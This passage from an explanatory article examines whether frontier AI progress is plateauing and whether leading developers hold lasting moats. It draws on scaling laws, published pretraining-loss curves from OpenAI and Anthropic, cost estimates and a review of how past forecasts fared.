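# Is AI progress levelling off, and do the leading developers keep their advantage?

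## What do people mean by a plateau and by a moat in AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most computing power (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). It also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers, which have less hardware but competitive models.

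A plateau in AI is a lasting fall in the rate at which models improve on some stated measure. A moat is an advantage that a developer's rivals cannot copy or compete away within a few years. People dispute whether the leading developers' models have reached a plateau and whether any developer has a moat. The two questions are linked because a developer recovers the cost of a better model only if the model really is better and rivals cannot soon sell its equal for less. A slowdown would also make it easier for rivals to catch up.

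### How developers make a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that the field's many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one simple process.

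The usual gauge of this stage is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Then do the same for every token and average the results:

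loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. "Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the same quantity.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan stressed that loss does not reflect any of this, because developers measure it on the raw pretrained model. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets the model apply it to a job.

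Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a query. Many current models write out long reasoning before they reply, so a hard question can take far more compute than an easy one.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026, however, that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP each, some far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where a commenter noted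 that the largest Claude models may still exceed it.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for converting computing operations (FLOP) into dollars. If the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 of Nvidia's H100-class processors about 47 days and costs between $170 million and $340 million, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

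That is a small part of what a developer spends. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, Denain and Wu attribute only about 10% to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Developers also pay for the compute to serve customers. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before.

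A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's app or programming interface.

### Four claims behind the word "plateau"

Someone who says AI has hit a plateau may mean that returns from pretraining, one stage of training, are shrinking, either because each further multiple of compute or data lowers the loss by less or because reductions in loss improve capability by less. Researchers test this claim with loss curves and with scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data and compute.

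A different claim is that test scores are rising more slowly. This can happen even while models keep improving, because a test becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. No later model can gain much on either, however good it is. Composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, are partly meant to avoid this problem.

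Other people mean a plateau in usefulness. They accept that scores are rising but doubt that users get correspondingly more done. Scores can overstate or understate gains in usefulness. A model might do well on exam questions and still fail in an office, where nobody has written the task down. But suppose a job takes 100 steps, any one of which can ruin it, and the steps fail independently. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on a test of single steps would go from finishing the job in 13% of attempts to finishing it in 37%, which nearly triples its value for that job.

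The boldest claim is that AI progress as a whole will stop. A single flat curve cannot establish this forecast, which requires pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the surrounding software all to stall, with nothing to replace them.

OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 shows how far apart these claims can lie. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, read off the chart that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Kaplan replied by setting some of the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays the figures:

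| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5, a larger model with distinctly better pretraining, scored 12 points below o3. So someone who watched only pretraining in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress had plateaued while test scores were climbing fast.

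It is harder to judge usefulness from such numbers. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had between 800 and 900 million weekly users by early 2026, which suggests that people found growing use for it, though only about 5% of them paid. Progress does not appear to have stopped altogether, since the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap.

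OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the chart's comparison, and the losses were measured on a small sample. A flat stretch also need not mean shrinking returns. Because the horizontal axis shows dates, a company may have got little from more pretraining or may have spent its compute elsewhere. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis, which would help distinguish the two.

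Open-weight models offer a separate check because outsiders can measure their losses directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose at about half the rate of the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

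### Where the moat debate came from

The investor Warren Buffett popularised "moat" as a business term for whatever keeps competitors from a company's profits, as a castle's moat keeps out attackers. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, lists the usual kinds: size that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry and a recognised brand. In a 1999 article, Buffett told investors to look for competitive advantage and "above all, the durability of that advantage".

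The word "moat" entered the AI debate through a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, circulated it internally in early April 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". It then appeared on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it.

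Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source developers overtook both. Meta had announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. By mid-March hobbyists were adapting LLaMA on a single consumer graphics card. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections that can be thousands of times smaller than a full update. A university group then built the chatbot Vicuna for about $300. Another chatbot, Koala, cost $100, and in a test human judges preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that the barrier to entry had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He also thought secrecy would not help, because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors and taking what they knew with them.

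The memo was right about how fast methods spread, but its prices are misleading. The few hundred dollars covered only the adaptation of a model that Meta had already paid to pretrain. Vicuna's developers also trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so their cheap model relied on an expensive one. Even if a judge cannot tell two chatbots apart in casual conversation, one may still be better at hard problems.

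Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, wrote that the leading laboratories had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital". *Models Aren't Moats* dates the remark to February 2025, and he repeated the point on stage in London that May. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that models were becoming commodities, interchangeable goods that compete on price, and that anyone with enough money could build one to rival the best. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose costs he put at around $1.6 billion.

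Capital in this sense keeps out poorly funded companies but doesn't protect rich companies from one another. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans (2026) wrote that about half a dozen organisations were shipping roughly equivalent models and overtaking one another every few weeks. He knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. Chatbots so far lacked the network effects of Windows and Instagram, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. He thought the industry might become like the making of airliners or advanced chips, where each generation costs more and only a few firms can stay in. Huge spending might then buy a company no more than "a seat at the table". Evans allowed that a breakthrough, such as models that keep learning from use, could change this.

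### Three tests of a moat

Much of the disagreement comes from people applying different tests. One test is whether rivals can soon match a capability, and by that test no current model has a moat. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than before.

Another test is whether the firm can charge more than its costs. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that give gross margins of 65% to 85%, depending on what one counts as the cost of serving customers. A seller of pure commodities could not earn that. Nicolas explains it by renewal. Anthropic and OpenAI bring out a new model about every eight weeks, so by the time open models have caught up with one, customers are paying extra for its successor. On OpenRouter, a marketplace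 where software developers buy model output, closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. (These are averages over whatever people bought, so they do not compare like with like.)

But gross margin leaves out most of the cost of building the next model, and a company whose lead lasts four months has to keep building new ones. The research firm Sacra estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against revenue of $33.2 billion. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, but excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions, it had a profit margin of 15%. Whether Anthropic passes the test therefore depends heavily on which costs are included.

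The remaining test is whether copying is expensive. If most research compute goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from publications, rumours or a leader's outputs can skip much of the search. It should then spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. In Denain and Wu's breakdown, the Chinese developer MiniMax fits this prediction, spending 22.6% on final runs against OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent 12.3%, which does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Even a cheaper copy may be too expensive for most companies if the original cost billions.

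### A lead is not a moat

A lead means having the best model today. A competitor's next release can end it, but the company that loses it may still keep its customers because they know the brand, have built their software around the product or find it already installed on their phones. Evans's 2026 essay gives two examples of how a model's quality and its popularity can differ. Meta's AI assistant was gaining users quickly, even though people in the industry considered its Llama 4 model a fiasco, because Meta could promote the assistant to its existing users. Anthropic's Claude was regularly at the top of the benchmarks, but hardly any consumers had heard of it.

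## Who has said that progress is stalling, and how have their predictions fared?

The claim that AI has hit a plateau is older than ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is now professor emeritus at New York University, made it in a March 2022 essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and all frontier models depend on it. At the time, developers improved their language models mainly by making them bigger, an approach Marcus thought was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

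### Marcus's wall

Marcus argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He added that the laws were only observed regularities and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 had found that extra size began to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

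Marcus's argument implied that larger models would become more fluent without reasoning much better. GPT-4, released a year later, contradicted this. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that GPT-4 aced a bar exam and gave programmers useful help. By July 2026, several AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

The essay had a stronger case when it argued that an AI system can do well in a demonstration and still be unable to do a job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Six years later, Marcus pointed out that AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

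As a remedy, Marcus also proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules of ordinary software. His main evidence was a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. He suspected that the deep-learning entries did badly because the game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot memorise it. Models now use symbolic tools when they write and run programs or send proofs to automatic checkers, but a neural network still controls when they use them.

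Marcus later described his claim more narrowly. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, said that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the 2022 essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI. This narrower claim has held up so far. Nobody has reached AGI by enlarging pretraining alone, and OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But it is much weaker than a claim of diminishing returns in 2022. It is also harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and developers now scale up reinforcement learning too.

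In the 2025 article, Marcus also predicted that inference compute would help mostly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and would work less well in the open-ended real world. That was a good guess about where the largest gains would come. He also told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon", because price wars and unreliable products would keep many AI companies from earning back their investments. He gave no date, so this prediction can't yet be proved wrong. But the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (one month's sales times twelve) has grown from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, to $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It is still unclear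 whether investors will get their money back.

### Orion and "There is no wall"

In November 2024 similar claims came from inside the industry. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some of the company's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May to expect something significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who tried Orion found a far smaller improvement than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and thought it might be no better than earlier models at coding. They blamed a shortage of good training text, and said that using AI-generated data to fill the gap made the new model resemble the old ones.

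Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery," he said. His view carried weight because he had been perhaps the most influential believer in scale. He also stood to benefit if scale mattered less, because his new company had far less money than its rivals.

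Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* Altman posted "There is no wall" on 14 November, without elaborating. Amodei said that anyone who eyeballed the rate of improvement would think human-level AI would arrive "by 2026 or 2027".

The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining than o1 but a lower score on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sutskever's remark fits what OpenAI later disclosed about its losses from 2023 to 2025, although they then started falling again. He described a lull in pretraining and did not say that AI as a whole had stalled.

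Altman's claim that there was no wall is hard to judge because he did not say which wall he meant. If he meant a wall for AI progress in general, evidence for his claim came within weeks, when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%.

Amodei's date is easier to check because Anthropic later spelled out what it meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, which expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. That August, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said things were "pretty well on track" for developers to be able to build such a system by the end of 2026. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*,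 which reports the remark, argues that progress has not stalled but still disagrees with Clark. The deadline has not quite passed. AI has met this standard in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, but nobody has shown that it meets the standard across most disciplines.

### GPT-5 and the middle position

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people found it underwhelming. Wildeford called it "a small step for intelligence", though "a giant leap for normal people". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said events had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* objects that GPT-5 was the only reason he gave.

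One release is weak evidence for that, because a developer may choose to build a model that is cheap to run for hundreds of millions of people even if it could build a better one. Some prominent sceptics declined to use GPT-5 as an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards the view that AI is normal technology might not have understood that view.

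Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took a middle position in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring very fast progress in 2025, with a model completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. No model was close to that. But the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, had still been growing quickly. On the tasks of METR, a research organisation that measures it, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

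So progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate. But by then developers had done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had produced a very large jump. The speed-up might also have been a one-time gain from o3. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

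He has since revised his estimate for the nearer date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, above his original estimate. He also came to expect much better performance on very large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. By the end of 2026, he expected models to succeed half the time at such jobs even when they would take a person years. For a 90% success rate, he expected the limit to be more like hours or days.

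### Narrower claims in 2026

Every five years, a panel of experts assesses the state of AI for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The third report, by a 12-person panel under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026. The first takeaway listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel finds that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much, and it expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

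Constantin's headline was that scaling "is running out of road", but the panel was predicting a change of method rather than a stall in progress. The report's last takeaway is that progress over the past five years came at an unprecedented pace, and that the next five will surprise people just as much if the pace holds. Neither takeaway has a date or a threshold, so it would be hard to say later whether either was right. The recent fall in OpenAI's losses suggests that at least one developer was still getting a lot from pretraining in 2026, though the losses do not show what it cost.

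The panel also made a claim about AI's usefulness, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effect does not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

The same goes for venture capitalist Olivia Moore's remark in August 2026 about diminishing returns for many tasks. Once a model summarises a meeting without mistakes, a better model has little to add, however much it improves at research mathematics. One can only test such a claim task by task. Naam (2026) is more definite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that models complete with 80% success at 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured.

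### How forecasters did

Most of these claims had no numbers attached, so formal forecasts are a useful comparison. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a set of forecasts on 14 January 2026. The longest measured time horizon then was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend since 2019 continued, the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because she thought the trend might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

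Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it had often guessed at their lengths. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The interval also includes Greenblatt's slower forecast. If the horizon doubled every 170 days, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 should have reached about six and a half hours.

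In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten other forecasts from January. Five were for tasks she had given AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year. AI had clearly played a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple visual novel, and was close to making a coherent four-minute video. Nobody had clearly shown it organising a child's birthday party.

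She had given about 20% to the other five tasks, which were harder. AI had arguably done one of them by finding mathematical results good enough for a top journal, though it might not have been able to write the paper. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was much worse than a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate seems a little high on a simple count, since she had expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. Much of the surprise came from mathematics. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI.

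Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, scored a wider range of people in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of the comparisons:

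| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | Time horizon at 80% success reaches 3 hours by end of 2026 | April 2026 |
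| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | An event in six months | Six to 18 months, as a rule of thumb |

Todd did not choose these questions at random. Some come from his 2025 article, whose numbers he says were not formal forecasts. Others he had answered for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and forecasters that he joined in August 2025. Of his five formal forecasts there, three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. Much of the list covers mathematics, coding and revenue, the areas where AI has most exceeded expectations, so a list with more questions about robots or weddings might have produced a different result.

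Other evidence supports him, at least on mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The event in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but few of those experts can have expected it so soon. The results of an older tournament are similar for benchmarks more generally. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the scores that models reached by 2025 on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%.

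Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 from an online survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on a programming test (88%, against 80.9%). Their large mistake was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

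Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, is among the most aggressive. Todd says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, although its revenue figure was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters have come to expect faster progress. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found in a survey in April and May that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. They had less to correct in their forecasts for the wider economy, because most had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who had expected the same, says there has been no such effect.

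## Has pretraining stopped paying off?

When Sutskever said in 2024 that pretraining had plateaued, outsiders could not check his claim, because OpenAI and its rivals kept their training losses secret. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own two weeks later. Loss falls slowly even when pretraining goes well, so it helps to know how fast researchers expected it to fall.

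### What the scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law. If a developer multiplies the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute by some factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting point. (Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, are now the Anthropic executives who disclosed its figures in 2026.) For a model with N parameters, D tokens of data and C operations of compute, the formulas are:

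L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

The researchers estimated the constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ from their experiments. Each formula assumes that nothing else limits the model, and the compute formula also assumes that the developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data. Some of the trends held across a range of more than ten million to one. The model's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

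These exponents are small. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute, which would take more than eight years to reach at the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that doubling the size of the model or the dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent.

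So returns shrink even when the law holds perfectly. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.00. A tenfold increase in compute brings it to 0.89, another tenfold to 0.79 and a third to 0.71. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. The law predicts these shrinking gains, so they are not evidence of a plateau. The law would have broken if ten times the compute, used equally well, no longer cut the loss by 11%.

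Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, then estimated the five constants that best fit the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

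The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, would lower the loss to about 1.86. The part above the 1.69 floor would shrink by 29%, but the total would fall by less than 4% because no amount of compute reduces the floor. Under this formula, halving Chinchilla's loss is impossible. The figure of a million times the compute comes from a formula without a floor, and it becomes less reliable as models get better.

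The teams also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Kaplan's team wanted most of it to go into size. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger but uses only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. Developers who had followed the older rule could therefore get better results from the same compute by training smaller models on more data.

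Neither law can predict a frontier model's loss precisely. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Its own estimates for the exponents were about 0.35 and 0.37. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. But when the researchers fitted it to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, its errors grew with the gap in compute. So if a very large model misses its predicted loss, the reason may only be that the prediction was bad.

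### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November 2026, admitting that it would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. It shows the losses of base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. These are some of the values:

| Model | Loss | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.372 |
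| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.403 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 0.405 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 0.416 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.761 | 0.467 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | about 0.732 | 0.481 |

The last column is e^−loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The increase from 0.405 to 0.467 compounds with each token, so for a typical passage of 100 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra's base model would give the actual text about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o's would.

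Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out the internal model. The best fit put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Different ways of fitting the trend give speedups of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

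Part of this drop only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. OpenAI had gone back to weaker base models in between. If we ignore those models, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The second rate is still nearly four times the first, which is close to the bottom of METR's range.

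According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should come at 0.68 to 0.70. The link with mathematics is an observation made after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

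### Anthropic's losses

Jared Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve on 4 December. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.225. (机器之心 puts Fable 5.2's release in September, but Anthropic announced it on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.)

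Claude's loss of 0.237 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.79 per token, far above GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.467. These figures don't show which model predicts code better, because each company measured its models on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict. Almost any model will have a low loss on a configuration file that repeats the same few lines, but not on a new algorithm. The companies may also split code into tokens differently, which changes the average.

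According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes are comparable. Even slopes are hard to compare, since a fall of 0.01 may be harder to achieve on one dataset than on another. It is safer to compare each company's rate of improvement with its own earlier rate. Claude 1 came out in the same month as GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as GPT-4.5, and Fable 5.2 in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra, so both companies can be measured over the same two periods. The loss of OpenAI's models fell 3.7 times as fast in the second period as in the first. The loss of Anthropic's models fell only about 1.4 times as fast, at 0.024 a year compared with 0.018.

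Among released models, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.013 from April to November 2026, or about 0.022 a year, although 机器之心 describes the curve as plunging that year. The loss fell faster among unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three models over three months are weak evidence of a trend. According to Techkoll, METR also found Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggested one possible reason, which is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

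### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

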